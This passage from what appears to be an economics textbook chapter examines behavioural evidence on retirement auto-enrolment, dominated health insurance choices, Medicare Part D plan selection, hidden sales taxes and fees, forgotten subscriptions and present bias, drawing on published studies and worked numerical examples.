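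Data on contributions cannot settle whether a government should be more patient than its citizens. But the survey in which 68 percent of employees thought they were saving too little suggests that many workers would agree that it should. The survey is weak evidence on its own, since people can tell a researcher they should save more without doing it. The deadline experiment is stronger evidence, because employees who had to choose, and were free to choose zero, put their own money into the plan much sooner.

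### The law in the United States and the United Kingdom

The Pension Protection Act of 2006 encouraged American employers to enrol workers in retirement plans automatically. The SECURE 2.0 Act of 2022 made automatic enrolment compulsory for most 401(k) plans established after December 29, 2022, starting with plan years that begin in 2025. These plans must enrol eligible workers at between 3 and 10 percent of pay and raise the rate by one point a year until it reaches at least 10 percent, though workers can opt out or choose another rate. Older plans are exempt, as are new businesses and those with ten or fewer employees.

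Federal law does not require private employers to offer a retirement plan. Oregon and several other states have passed laws requiring employers without one to enrol their staff in individual retirement accounts. *Nudging Policies and Retirement Saving* (2025) describes these schemes as covering all employees who lack a qualified plan at work.

The United Kingdom goes further by requiring employers, under the Pensions Act 2008, to provide a workplace pension, enrol eligible workers and contribute to it. In 2025 the duty applied to workers between 22 and the state pension age who earned more than 10,000 pounds a year. A 2023 law allows ministers to lower the starting age to 18, but they had not done so by mid-2025.

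The minimum total contribution rose in stages from 2 to 8 percent of earnings within a set band. Choi and colleagues note that opt-outs did not increase significantly as it rose. However, the employer's minimum contribution rose from 1 to 3 percent over the same period, so workers also had a growing financial reason to stay enrolled.

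## Choosing a health insurance plan

A choice between health insurance plans can be clearly wrong, unlike a worker's choice of how much to save for retirement, which is hard to judge. Suppose an employer offers Nina two plans that cover the same treatments from the same doctors. Each has a premium, which she pays whether or not she falls ill, and a deductible, the amount of her own medical bills she must pay each year before the insurance pays anything. To keep the example simple, both plans pay everything above the deductible. The second plan's deductible is 500 dollars lower, but its premium is 650 dollars higher after tax.

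| Nina's medical bills | Total cost with premium $1,000, deductible $1,000 | Total cost with premium $1,650, deductible $500 | Extra cost of the lower deductible |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1,000 | $1,650 | $650 |
| $500 | $1,500 | $2,150 | $650 |
| $750 | $1,750 | $2,150 | $400 |
| $1,000 or more | $2,000 | $2,150 | $150 |

The second plan costs Nina at least 150 dollars more whatever happens, so economists call it dominated. People who dislike risk will often pay extra for insurance, but a dislike of risk cannot justify this choice, because the second plan leaves her with less money even in her worst year.

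### An employer with 48 plans

*Choose to Lose* (2017), by Saurabh Bhargava, George Loewenstein and Justin Sydnor, describes a large American firm that let employees build their own health plan by choosing a deductible, a limit on their yearly costs and two other payment terms. The 48 possible plans differed only in these terms and in their premiums. Nearly every plan with a lower deductible was dominated by an otherwise identical plan with a higher one.

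Most of the 23,894 employees chose a dominated plan and, as a result, overspent by the equivalent of 24 percent of their premiums. Low-paid employees were significantly more likely to make this mistake, and most employees did not switch to a better plan the following year.

Bhargava and colleagues concluded from experiments with hypothetical choices that people chose dominated plans mostly because they did not understand how health insurance works. The experiments also tested other explanations. A defender of the standard model could argue that a worker with no savings may prefer a higher premium, spread over the year, to a 1,000-dollar bill in January. Others may have given up on comparing 48 plans. Bhargava and colleagues concluded that neither an informed dislike of high deductibles nor the size of the menu was the main cause.

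Other employers offer similar menus. Liu and Sydnor (2022), in *Dominated Options in Health-Insurance Plans*, studied firms that offer both a high-deductible and a low-deductible plan. They estimated that at roughly half of these firms, the high-deductible plan is financially better whatever medical bills an employee expects, with an expected saving that is typically more than 500 dollars a year. Employers may create these menus unintentionally. If workers with high medical bills tend to choose the low-deductible plan, it will cost much more per member, and if the employer passes that difference on through premiums, the extra premium can easily exceed what the lower deductible is worth.

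If Nina uses the same medical care under either plan, the money she loses by choosing the dominated one goes to her employer or her colleagues. When her bills are 2,000 dollars, the plan collects an extra 650 dollars from her and pays out an extra 500, so it gains the 150 dollars she loses. Her mistake redistributes money without necessarily making the group poorer. But if low-paid workers make this mistake most often, the money tends to come from the people who can least afford to lose it.

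### Staying in last year's plan

Even a well-informed choice can become a bad one when premiums change. Handel (2013), in *Adverse Selection and Inertia in Health Insurance Markets*, studied a large firm that introduced a new set of plans and required all employees to choose one. In later years, employees who did nothing kept their plan by default. Premiums then changed so much that one plan became dominated for some of its members, yet most stayed in it.

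New employees had no earlier plan to fall back on, so Handel could use them to measure the effect of this default. He compared about 1,500 people who joined just before the premiums changed with about 1,500 who joined just after. The two groups were almost identical demographically and faced the same prices in the second year. But the newer employees were much less likely to choose comprehensive insurance, which had become more expensive, while many of the earlier group still had it. Handel's summary for the London School of Economics, *Nudging people with better information may actually hurt health insurance markets* (2014), puts the average cost of inertia at 2,032 dollars per employee per year. Few people would knowingly give up that much money to avoid spending an afternoon comparing plans.

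### How better choices can make a market worse

Handel found that if the firm helped its employees switch plans, they could end up worse off as a group because of adverse selection, the tendency of people with high expected costs to choose the most generous insurance.

Suppose three workers, Gail, Hugo and Iris, can choose between a basic plan and a comprehensive one. The comprehensive plan pays some bills that the basic plan does not. Each worker values this extra coverage at 500 dollars more than the expected total of those bills, because it also protects them from risk.

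| | Expected extra bills paid by the comprehensive plan | Value of the comprehensive plan to the worker |
|---|---|---|
| Gail | $1,000 | $1,500 |
| Hugo | $2,000 | $2,500 |
| Iris | $6,000 | $6,500 |

All three value the extra coverage at more than it costs to provide, so total welfare is highest when they all have it. But the employer charges everyone in the comprehensive plan the same extra premium, equal to the members' average extra bills.

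1. At first, all three are in the comprehensive plan out of habit, and each pays an extra 9,000 ÷ 3 = 3,000 dollars.
2. The employer sends out a clear comparison of the plans. Gail sees that she is paying 3,000 dollars for something worth 1,500 to her, and moves to the basic plan.
3. The average for Hugo and Iris is now 4,000 dollars. Hugo values the coverage at only 2,500, so he leaves too.
4. Iris stays and pays the full 6,000 dollars.

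Compared with the start, Gail is 1,500 dollars better off and Hugo 500, but Iris is 3,000 dollars worse off. Together the three have lost 1,000 dollars, the value of the risk protection that Gail and Hugo gave up. Neither Gail nor Hugo made a mistake, but their inertia had kept Iris's premium down, much as a compulsory scheme would have.

When Handel simulated a policy that reduced inertia at the firm, employees made better individual choices, but the welfare loss from adverse selection roughly doubled. This result is a problem for both nudges and the efficiency argument. The first welfare theorem does not apply when insurers cannot price according to each customer's expected costs, so correcting one failure of its assumptions can make another worse.

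The employer can avoid this trade-off by changing how it sets premiums. Suppose it charges each of the three workers 2,000 dollars whichever plan they choose, and another 1,000 for the comprehensive plan. All three now want comprehensive coverage, because even Gail values the extra coverage at 1,500 dollars, and the employer still collects 9,000 dollars. Many insurance markets do something similar through risk adjustment, which transfers money from insurers with healthier members to those with sicker ones.

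California's health insurance exchange, where individuals buy their own coverage, has risk adjustment and four dominant insurers. *Inertia, Market Power, and Adverse Selection in Health Insurance* estimates that eliminating inertia in this market would worsen adverse selection but still reduce average premiums by 13.2 percent and raise welfare by $902 per person per year. Insurers can charge more when their customers rarely leave, so making people more willing to switch lowers prices. The estimated benefits are much smaller in markets without risk adjustment or without powerful insurers, which helps explain the opposite result at the firm Handel studied.

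### The dispute over Medicare drug plans

The largest dispute about insurance choices concerns Medicare Part D, which has subsidized prescription drug insurance for older Americans since 2006. Private companies sell the plans, and a typical retiree could choose from more than 40 in the first year. A standard plan that year paid nothing towards the first 250 dollars of drug costs and then paid most of the cost up to a limit. Patients paid everything above that limit across a wide gap, called the "donut hole", until their drug costs reached 5,100 dollars. The plan paid 95 percent of costs above that amount.

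Abaluck and Gruber (2011), in *Choice Inconsistencies among the Elderly*, used pharmacy records for 477,393 people to calculate what each would have paid in every available plan. Only 12.2 percent had chosen the cheapest one, and the average person could have saved 30.9 percent of their spending on premiums and drugs. Some companies may have set low premiums in 2006 to attract customers and raised them later, but the potential saving was still 25 percent with 2007 premiums.

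A retiree might sensibly pay more for a plan that makes her costs more predictable. However, more than 70 percent of people could have found a cheaper plan without increasing the variability of their costs. Abaluck and Gruber then estimated how much weight people gave to different features of a plan, using a model that in simplified form is

value of plan = β₀ × premium + β₁ × expected drug costs + β₂ × variance of costs + other features.

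If a person chooses rationally, β₀ should equal β₁, because a dollar spent on premiums is worth the same to her as a dollar spent at the pharmacy. A higher variance should make a plan less attractive if she dislikes risk. Features such as the deductible should have no further effect once the model includes their effect on her own costs. The estimates violated all three conditions, although the result for variance was less robust than the others. People gave much more weight to premiums than to drug costs. For example, someone who counts premiums double will prefer a plan with a $300 premium and $700 in expected drug costs to one with a $500 premium and $400 in expected drug costs, even though the second is $100 cheaper.

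Abaluck and Gruber estimated that these mistakes cost people the equivalent of 27 percent of their spending on premiums and drugs. In *Which Models Can We Trust to Evaluate Consumer Decision Making?*, Ketcham, Kuminoff and Powers (2015) repeated the analysis with government records and objected to how it identified mistakes. More than two-thirds of the estimated loss came from treating everything the model could not explain as an error. For instance, if a retiree picked a plan for its mail-order service, the method could count her choice as a mistake.

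They also added meaningless "placebo" features to the plans. According to the model, people were willing to pay about as much for these as for most of the real features whose influence on choices Abaluck and Gruber had interpreted as mistakes. A version of the model without the three mistakes predicted choices in other markets about as well as the version with them, and often better.

Ketcham and colleagues tested whether each choice could have been the best one under at least one reasonable set of preferences, much as economists test whether a shopper's purchases fit a stable ranking. They allowed for people valuing one insurer's service more than another's. Between 2006 and 2010, 79 percent of choices passed this test.

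This test is easy to pass. A retiree who pays 1,000 dollars more for a familiar insurer can pass because the researchers cannot rule out that its service is worth that much to her. Ketcham and colleagues acknowledge the problem, but calculate that the median person needed to value the insurer's quality at only 47 dollars a year for the choice to make sense. In a reply, Abaluck and Gruber (2016) argue that such tests are bound to miss mistakes, and report that their model fits the data better than the standard one on comprehensive measures.

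The 79 percent figure seems too weak to show that most people choose well, but the placebo test is a good reason to distrust the 27 percent estimate. The 21 percent of choices that failed are also evidence of a problem, although the test assumes that people knew which drugs they would need. Two of the critics have since moved towards a middle position. In *Evaluating Consumers' Choices of Medicare Part D Plans*, Keane, Ketcham and colleagues divide consumers into three behavioural types, call only one of them "rational", and say that choices in this market do not fully reveal preferences.

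### Do people learn?

If these were beginners' mistakes, they should have become rarer as retirees gained experience. Ketcham, Claudio Lucarelli and co-authors reported in 2012 that people in their sample overspent by $298 less in 2007 than in 2006, and that those who had overspent most improved most. Some of that improvement could have happened without learning, since an unusually bad year is likely to be followed by a more ordinary one. Ketcham, Kuminoff and Powers also found that the odds of choosing an inferior plan fell between 2006 and 2010, even though more such plans were available.

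Abaluck and Gruber (2013) reached a less hopeful conclusion in *Evolving Choice Inconsistencies in Choice of Prescription Drug Insurance*, using a complete set of Part D claims. The savings people missed grew over the first four years, and there was little sign that individuals learned to choose better with experience or that new members chose better than earlier ones had. Inertia was part of the reason, but people would have made substantial errors without it.

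It is hard to learn from a bad choice of insurance plan because the mistake is not obvious. A retiree sees what her plan cost her, but not what she would have paid under the others, and she chooses only once a year.

### Smaller menus, better defaults and more information

A government could respond by offering fewer plans. In a 2006 survey, 60 percent of older Americans agreed that Medicare should select a handful of plans to make choosing easier. Abaluck and Gruber estimate that limiting people to the three plans with the lowest average cost would probably have raised their welfare, if premiums had stayed the same. An earlier study by Lucarelli, Jeffrey Prince and Kosali Simon found that offering fewer plans would cause large losses, but it assumed that people were already choosing optimally, and removing an option can never help people who do.

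Which plans are offered may matter more than how many. The experiments by Bhargava and colleagues suggest that many people would still pick a dominated plan from a short list. Removing dominated plans is easier to justify than removing merely unpopular ones, because nobody who understood the prices would choose a dominated plan, except perhaps to spread out payments. In Part D, by contrast, the best plan depends on which drugs a person takes, so a list of three could leave out the right plan for someone with an unusual prescription.

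Jeffrey Kling and colleagues sent some members of Medicare Part D, the prescription drug program, a letter listing what each plan would cost them, given the drugs they took. They sent others a letter directing them to Medicare's website, where they could look up the same figures. In results published in 2012, 28 percent of the first group switched plans, compared with 17 percent of the second, and the personalized letter reduced predicted costs by about 100 dollars a year per person. The small effort of looking up the figures had therefore kept some people from using free information.

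Later trials had mixed results. In Colorado, Keith Ericson and colleagues told people who had bought their own insurance how much they could save. They reported in 2017 that the messages led more people to shop around but did not lead more to switch. In a trial published in 2024, Kate Bundorf, Maria Polyakova and Ming Tai-Seale tested software that calculated each user's Part D costs. The software increased switching and savings, especially when it also recommended plans. But the people who would have benefited most were the least likely to take part, which limits what a voluntary tool can do.

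Default plans affect even people who never open a letter or use software to compare their options. *The Behavioral Foundations of Default Effects* (2023), by Zarek Brot-Goldberg, Timothy Layton and co-authors, studies low-income Part D members, whom Medicare assigns to a plan at random if they do not choose one. The assigned plan had large and lasting effects on which plan people were in and which drugs they used. People were hardly more likely to leave a plan that covered their drugs badly than one that covered them well, even when staying meant going without medicines. Pension savers, by contrast, do respond when an employer moves the default further from what they want.

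This is a strong argument for replacing random assignment with a default based on each person's prescriptions. The government already holds the records it would need, and members could still choose another plan. The case for a personalized default is weaker at a firm like the one Handel studied, unless the employer also changes how it sets premiums. Otherwise, automatically moving healthy workers to cheaper plans would raise the cost of comprehensive coverage for their sicker colleagues.

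## Hidden fees and automatic renewals

American shops usually leave sales tax off the shelf price, and many websites add fees only at the last step, so buyers often don't see the full price of even a deodorant or a concert ticket until checkout. A rational consumer responds to the total, however the seller divides it up. Economists have tested whether people do this by changing how much of the total they see at first.

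### Sales tax on the shelf

In *Salience and Taxation*, Chetty, Looney and Kroft (2008) describe an experiment at a supermarket in Northern California, where the till adds a sales tax of 7.375 percent. For three weeks in early 2006, they placed a second tag under the usual price tag of about 750 cosmetics, hair accessories and deodorants. The new tag repeated the shelf price and gave the total with tax. Each product still cost the same at the till.

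The researchers first checked that people understood the tags. They showed students a photograph of an ordinary shelf and asked what two of the products would cost at the till. Only 18 percent came within 25 cents of the right total, compared with 75 percent when the shelf had the new tags.

In the store, average weekly sales per tagged product category fell by 1.30 units, while sales of other toiletries rose by 0.84. The estimated effect of the tags was a fall of 2.2 units from a base of 29, or 7.6 percent, after a small adjustment for trends at two similar stores without them.

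Chetty and colleagues used this figure to work out how much attention shoppers normally paid to the tax. Sales of these products fall by about 1.59 percent when their prices rise by 1 percent. If shoppers had been ignoring the tax completely, the tags should have reduced sales by 1.59 × 7.375 = 11.7 percent. If shoppers had been counting it in full, the tags should have had no effect. The implied level of attention is

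1 − 7.6 / (1.59 × 7.375) = 0.35,

which means that shoppers acted as if the tax were 35 percent of its actual size. On a 10-dollar item, they overlooked about 48 of the 74 cents of tax. This is a bias measured in money, and the tags make it possible to estimate because they show what people buy when they can see the whole price. Chetty and colleagues assume that those choices reveal what shoppers really want.

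The hundreds of new tags might have discouraged shoppers regardless of what was printed on them, so the researchers also studied beer. Most American states charge both an excise tax on beer, which is included in the posted price, and a sales tax, which is added at the register. Using state tax changes between 1970 and 2003, the researchers found that an excise tax that raised the price by 1 percent reduced consumption by about 0.84 percent, while the same increase through sales tax reduced it by about 0.03 percent. After adjusting for the fact that sales tax also raises the price of many other goods, they estimated that people responded to it as if it were only 6 percent of its actual size. The gap remained after three years, so slow learning does not seem to explain it.

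Customers apparently knew about the tax but left it out when deciding what to buy. The researchers questioned 91 customers at the supermarket, and three-quarters knew the tax rate to within half a percentage point. Shown eight products, the median customer correctly said whether the tax applied for seven of them.

### When ignoring a cost makes sense

A defender of the standard model can reply that these shoppers were sensible. According to the theory of rational inattention, attention takes effort, so people save it for decisions in which it makes enough difference. Chetty and colleagues give the example of someone who spends 1,000 dollars on a good and ignores a 10 percent tax on it. If she had noticed the tax, she would have bought about 100 dollars' worth less. She loses between almost nothing and about 10 cents on each dollar of shelf price in those extra purchases, or about 5 dollars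 in total.

By the same calculation, a shopper who spends 100 dollars a year on the toiletries in the experiment loses about 43 cents a year, even if she ignores the tax entirely. Few people would think it worth working out the tax in the aisle to save that amount.

Because such losses grow with the square of the error, ignoring a tax three times as high costs about nine times as much. If people ration their attention sensibly, they should notice high taxes more than low ones. In *Attention Variation and Welfare* (2018), Taubinsky and Rees-Jones tested this online with 2,998 Americans. Participants stated the highest shelf price they would pay for each of 20 household products, with and without tax. The researchers gave some of them 20 dollars and carried out one of their decisions, so participants had a financial reason to answer honestly.

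Participants reacted to their city's normal tax as if it were 25 percent of its actual size. When the tax was three times as high, they reacted as if it were just under 50 percent of its actual size. They also tended to neglect the tax more on products under 5 dollars.

This supports rational inattention, but the theory is hard to refute without a separate measure of mental effort, because almost any degree of neglect is sensible if thinking takes enough effort. Morrison and Taubinsky report in *Rules of Thumb and Attention Elasticities* that some shoppers consistently overreact to sales taxes. Neglect and overreaction both shrink when more money is at stake, which suggests that people use rough rules of thumb for small amounts and calculate more carefully for large ones.

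A government planning a tax increase can underestimate how strongly shoppers will react if they become more attentive as the tax rate rises. If shoppers treat an 8 percent tax as 2 percent, the government may expect them to treat a 16-point increase as 4 points. But if they treat the new 24 percent tax as 12 percent, they will react as if the tax had risen by 10 points, because they now notice more of the original tax too.

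The efficiency cost of a tax also depends on how much shoppers differ in their attention to it. If everyone neglected the tax equally, it might do less damage, because fewer people would give up goods that they value at more than the cost of supplying them. But if some neglect it more than others, goods can go to people who value them less. For example, an item might cost 10 dollars plus 1 dollar of tax. Ruth values it at 10.20 dollars and ignores the tax, so she buys it. Omar values it at 10.80 dollars and counts the tax, so he does not. If each had counted half the tax, only Omar would have bought it. One item is sold either way, but Ruth values it 60 cents less than Omar does. Taubinsky and Rees-Jones estimate that such differences make the efficiency cost of ordinary sales taxes more than 200 percent higher than it would be if everyone made the same mistake.

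Sales figures alone may not show that buyers are inattentive. Patel (2025), in *Price-Based Attention and Welfare*, models shoppers who share the same tastes but stop considering a product once its price passes a personal threshold. Their purchases can look exactly like those of fully attentive shoppers with different tastes. If a shopper stops buying a product at 12 dollars, economists would normally infer that it was worth 12 dollars to her. If it was worth 20 and she had only stopped considering it, she lost much more from the price rise than they would infer.

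### Fees at the checkout

StubHub, a website where people resell event tickets, has tested how the timing of when it reveals its fees affects its sales. From January 2014 the site showed prices with all fees included. Between August 19 and August 31, 2015, it randomly assigned half of its American visitors to a version that added the fees, about 15 percent, only at checkout. Blake, Moshary and colleagues (2020), in *Price Salience and Product Choice*, analysed the results for several million users.

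| Visitors' behaviour | Effect of showing fees late |
|---|---|
| Chance of selecting a ticket | +19% |
| Chance of buying after reaching the final page | −45% |
| Chance of buying at least once | +14% |
| Average spending by those who bought | +5% |
| Average spending per visitor | +21% |

Many people backed out when they saw the fee, as a rational buyer might, but so many more had selected a ticket that purchases still rose. Buyers also chose more expensive seats, often closer to the stage, so some of the extra spending paid for a better view. But someone who values a seat at 105 dollars, selects it at a listed price of 100 and then pays 115 is 10 dollars worse off than if she had not bought it.

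Buyers could see the total before they paid, so they could have gone back and chosen again. Blake and colleagues suggest that some were reluctant to give up a seat they had already picked, much as owners were reluctant to part with their mugs, and that searching again takes effort. Visitors who saw the fees late did go back to other listings more often, which suggests that they found it harder to compare prices.

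Experience with the site reduced the effect only a little. Showing the fee late raised spending by 15 percent among people who had visited the site at least ten times before, compared with 22 percent among new visitors. Frequent visitors may differ from new ones in other ways, such as income, but many had probably seen the fee before.

Revealing a fee late does not always increase sales. Blake and colleagues describe a study of more than 34,000 online customers of a large German cinema, which waited until checkout to reveal a surcharge for 3D films. More customers started to buy a ticket, but more also gave up at the end, and the two effects cancelled out. This may be because the cinema's customers only had to reconsider one film, while StubHub's had to compare many seats again.

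After its 2015 experiment, StubHub switched the whole site to late fees.

### Why competition may not help

If hidden fees hurt customers, a competitor should be able to attract them by quoting the full price upfront. Carl Shapiro made this argument in 1995 about manufacturers that sell equipment cheaply and charge a lot for parts and service. One manufacturer could raise the price of its equipment, cut the later charges, and advertise a lower total. Rational customers would also be suspicious of any seller that hid its charges.

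Gabaix and Laibson's *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (2006) showed that competition can fail to expose hidden charges even when advertising is free. A version of their hotel example shows why. Every room costs 100 dollars to supply. Half the guests do not think about extras, such as parking and telephone calls, when they book, and each ends up paying 30 dollars for extras that cost the hotel nothing. This brings in an average of 15 dollars a room, so competition pushes the posted price down to 85 dollars. The other guests know about the charges and avoid them, for example by taking a taxi instead of bringing a car, at a cost of 10 dollars in money and inconvenience.

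Now a rival opens that charges 100 dollars and includes all the extras.

| | Hotel with hidden charges | Honest rival |
|---|---|---|
| What an unaware guest expects to pay | $85 | $100 |
| What an unaware guest actually pays | $115 | $100 |
| An informed guest's cost, including inconvenience | $95 | $100 |

The rival hotel attracts no guests. Guests who are unaware of the extra charges see only that its rooms cost 15 dollars more, while informed guests get a better deal by booking the first hotel's 85-dollar room and avoiding the extras. Advertising the first hotel's charges does not help the rival either, because guests who learn about them will also book the cheaper room. Gabaix and Laibson call this the "curse of debiasing", because a firm that educates customers helps them but gains no business by doing so.

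The argument depends on how many guests are unaware and how easily the others can avoid the charges. In the model, firms can keep charges hidden if the share of unaware guests is greater than the cost of avoiding the extras divided by their price. Here that ratio is 10/30, or one third. If avoiding the extras cost 20 dollars, an informed guest would pay 105 dollars at the first hotel and prefer the honest rival. The rival would also win informed guests if only a fifth of guests were unaware, because the extras would then bring in an average of 6 dollars a room, the posted price would be 94, and an informed guest would pay 104.

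Customers may learn to avoid the charges over time. Gabaix and Laibson cite evidence that people pay fewer such fees the longer they have been with a bank. But they point out that new customers keep arriving, people forget what they have learned, and firms invent new charges.

Competition still does some good in this example, because the hotels make no excess profit and guests pay 100 dollars a room on average. But unaware guests pay 20 dollars more than informed guests, even after counting the informed guests' inconvenience. The 10 dollars each informed guest spends avoiding the extras is also wasted, because the extras cost the hotel nothing to supply.

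StubHub's fee is different because buyers can't avoid it. An informed buyer has no reason to prefer a site that reveals the fee late, but an unaware buyer may choose whichever site looks cheapest at first. Ticketmaster and other ticket sites also showed their fees late, so StubHub's return to the practice is what we would expect if showing the full price from the start put a seller at a disadvantage.

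### Subscriptions that people forget

Companies can use subscriptions to exploit inattention even when the price is clear from the start, because most subscriptions renew until the customer cancels. Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025), in *Selling Subscriptions*, studied ten large American services, including entertainment, home security and newspapers, using payment records from a card network. When a card expires or is lost, the customer usually has to enter new details to keep the subscription. Cancellations rose sharply in that month at all ten services, which suggests that some customers had been paying for services they no longer wanted.

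Einav and colleagues fitted a model in which subscribers only sometimes consider whether to cancel. They estimated that the chance of doing so in an ordinary month averages 18 percent and ranges from 4 to 50 percent across services. At 18 percent, someone who no longer wants a subscription takes five or six months on average to consider cancelling it. If it costs 15 dollars a month, she may waste 70 or 80 dollars, so rational inattention is a weaker defence here than it is for a small purchase like deodorant.

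According to the model, inattention increased the services' revenue from existing subscribers by 87 percent on average, and by between 14 and more than 200 percent depending on the service. The same cancellations fit a model in which people pay full attention but find it a nuisance to cancel or enter new card details. That model gives an average increase of 120 percent. Einav and colleagues think inattention is probably the more important cause, but describe the evidence as circumstantial.

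Their data include only people who had signed up. People who expect to forget to cancel may not sign up at all. Miller, Sahni and Strulov-Shlain (2026), in *Sophisticated Consumers with Inertia*, looked for such people in an experiment with 1.4 million readers who had reached a European newspaper's paywall. Each could take a cheap or free trial lasting two or four weeks. For some, the trial would become a full-price subscription unless they cancelled, while for others it would end automatically.

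During the trial period, 35 percent fewer readers took out any subscription when the offer renewed automatically. Just after the trials ended, the group with automatic renewal spent 20 to 38 percent more days subscribed than the group without it, because some people failed to cancel, but many of those who had stayed hardly used the website. After a year, the group with automatic renewal had fallen behind in days subscribed as well. Over 20 months, 23 percent fewer of its members had subscribed at all.

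Miller and colleagues estimate that 35 to 55 percent of readers cancel when they want to. The rest have an 81 to 85 percent chance each month of failing to cancel a subscription they no longer want, close to the 82 percent implied by Einav and colleagues' average. But 83 to 92 percent of this group are "sophisticated", meaning they know this about themselves. The model treats the others in this group as completely naive, with no category for people who recognize the problem but underestimate it, so the exact shares are uncertain.

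Sophisticated readers avoid paying for subscriptions they do not want, but they also miss trials they would have enjoyed. Suppose a reader values the newspaper at 4 euros a month and would have to pay 10 after a free month. If she has an 85 percent chance of failing to cancel each month, she can expect to pay for nearly six unwanted months, at a net loss of about 34 euros. She therefore has good reason to turn down a free month worth 4 euros to her, which she would have accepted if the trial had ended automatically. She loses out in the same way as the hotel guest who takes a taxi to avoid the parking charge.

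This newspaper would have had more subscribers if it had let trials end automatically, so competition may sometimes discourage firms from exploiting inertia. A firm that looks only at the customers who accept its offers could easily miss this. Among readers who took a trial, those with automatic renewal were far more likely to become paying subscribers, but Miller and colleagues estimate that naive readers were up to five times as common in this group as in the population. Sellers may also adjust other parts of the offer, such as the length of the trial. *Automatic Renewal Trials and Rationally Inattentive Customer* (2025) models trial length as a way for the seller to influence how attentive customers are.

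### Do sellers raise other prices?

If a government bans one fee, firms may raise another price to make up for it. In the hotel example, a ban on charging for extras would raise the room price from 85 to 100 dollars. Unaware guests would save 15 dollars each, and informed guests would lose 5. The average gain of 5 dollars comes from sparing guests inconvenience. Whether real customers gain depends on how competitive the market is and what the hidden fees were paying for.

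The best evidence comes from the CARD Act, a 2009 American law that limited several credit card fees. In *Regulating Consumer Financial Products*, Agarwal, Chomsisengphet and colleagues (2015) used data on 160 million accounts to compare consumer cards with small business cards, which the law did not cover. The fee limits reduced borrowing costs by 1.6 percent of average balances a year, and by more than 5.3 percent for people with credit scores below 660. Agarwal and colleagues found no sign that banks raised interest charges or lent less in response, and estimated that consumers saved $11.9 billion a year.

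If fierce competition had been returning the fee revenue to customers through cheaper credit, we would expect interest charges to have risen when the fees fell. They did not, so the fees were probably adding to banks' profits. The study could not determine the longer-run effects on investment or industry structure.

The same law required statements to show how much interest customers would save by paying off their balance in 36 months instead of making the minimum payment. The disclosure raised the share of account holders who paid the 36-month amount by only 0.5 percentage points from a base of 5.7 percent, and it did not detectably change total payments. In this case, limiting fees did much more for consumers than giving them information.

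Mobile phone alerts may even have made customers worse off. Under pressure from the regulator, American phone companies agreed to warn customers who had used up their monthly allowance, after which calls cost more. Grubb and Osborne (2015), in *Cellular Service Demand*, used phone bills from 2002 to 2004 to predict how such alerts would have affected customers at the time. They found that customers lost track of their usage and underestimated how much it varied, so the alerts would have given them useful information. But they estimated that once companies had adjusted their prices, the average customer would have been $33 a year worse off.

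Grubb notes in *Dynamic Nonlinear Pricing* that when customers are inattentive, a firm can use surprise charges either to exploit their mistaken expectations or to charge different customers different prices more efficiently. A rule that removes the charges may stop the useful practice as well as the exploitation.

The prediction depends on whose bills economists study. Grubb and Osborne's data came from customers of a single company. Jiang (2014) used nationally representative data covering all companies and estimated that the rule would benefit consumers on average, because heavy users would gain more in total than the majority would lose.

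The credit card study deserves more weight because it measured what happened after a law took effect, while both phone studies rely on models of how companies would respond. But the policies also differed. The credit card law limited fees, while under the phone policy customers would be told when they were about to pay them. The studies suggest that a regulator should check whether other prices rise before counting lower fees as a gain.

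### Fee and cancellation rules

In the United States, a Federal Trade Commission rule on hidden fees took effect on May 12, 2025. It requires businesses that sell live-event tickets or short-term lodging to include all mandatory fees in any price they advertise, though they can leave out taxes and optional extras. The rule therefore covers fees like StubHub's, but not the supermarket's sales tax or an optional hotel parking charge.

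The commission's "click to cancel" rule, announced in October 2024, would have required companies to be truthful about subscriptions and, as Miller and colleagues describe it, to make cancelling as easy as signing up. The federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit struck down the rule in July 2025, days before its main provisions were due to take effect. The court found that the commission had skipped a preliminary cost-benefit analysis that the law requires for rules with large economic effects. It did not decide that easy cancellation was a bad policy. A 2010 law still requires online sellers to disclose the terms of automatic renewals, obtain customers' consent and offer a simple way to stop the charges.

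Easier cancellation helps people who are put off by the effort, but it does little for those who have forgotten they are paying. Einav and colleagues estimate that requiring customers to actively renew every six months would remove 45 percent of the extra revenue sellers gain from inattention. Their estimate holds prices and the number of sign-ups fixed, although both would probably change.

Since April 2025, the UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 has required businesses to include mandatory fees in their advertised prices. The Act also provides for reminders before subscriptions renew and easier ways to cancel, but the government chose to start those duties later.

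Shops in the European Union must include taxes in the prices they display, so customers there do not have to add the tax themselves, as Californian shoppers neglected to do. Since June 19, 2026, EU law has also required businesses that sell online to provide an easy electronic way to withdraw from a contract when customers have a legal right to do so. That right usually lasts 14 days, so it helps someone who quickly regrets subscribing but not someone who forgets about the subscription for six months.

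## Gym memberships and payday loans: predicting one's own behaviour

Some newspaper readers turned down a trial subscription because they expected to forget to cancel it. People who join a gym or take out a short-term loan also have to predict their own behaviour, because the value of the deal depends on what they do later. Economists who compared such predictions with later behaviour found that gym members predicted much less accurately than borrowers paying almost 400 percent annual interest.

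### The model of present bias

In the standard model, people discount the future at a constant rate. They give an outcome one period away a weight of δ and an outcome two periods away a weight of δ², where δ is very close to 1 if the periods are days or weeks. Someone who prefers a plan on Sunday will still prefer it on Wednesday, unless she learns something new in between.

The model of present bias adds a second number, β, between 0 and 1. The weights on successive periods become

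1, βδ, βδ², βδ³, and so on.

The model multiplies the weight of every future cost and benefit by the same extra factor, β, which is below 1 for people who give immediate costs and benefits relatively more weight. If β is 1, the model reduces to the standard one.

Suppose Vera's β is 0.6 and her δ is 1. A gym visit gives her health benefits worth 20 dollars later, but requires a 10-dollar fee and effort equivalent to 6 dollars. On Sunday she considers going on Wednesday. The fee, the effort and the benefits are all in the future, so the visit is worth 0.6 × 20 − 0.6 × 16 = 2.40 dollars to her, and she plans to go. On Wednesday the fee and the effort are immediate, so the visit is worth 0.6 × 20 − 16 = −4 dollars, and she stays at home.

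Economists write β̃ for the β that a person expects to have in the future. A sophisticated person has β̃ = β, a fully naive person has β̃ = 1, and a partially naive person has a β̃ between the two. Vera will wrongly predict that she will go on Wednesday if her β̃ is above 0.8.

Suppose the gym also offers a membership for 75 dollars a month, with no charge at the door. Vera has time to exercise on 12 days a month. Six are easy days like the one above. On the other six she is tired, so the effort is equivalent to losing 15 dollars.

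| How she pays | Type of day | Cost that day | Plans to go? | Goes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the door | Easy | $16 | Yes | No |
| At the door | Hard | $25 | No | No |
| Membership | Easy | $6 | Yes | Yes |
| Membership | Hard | $15 | Yes | No |

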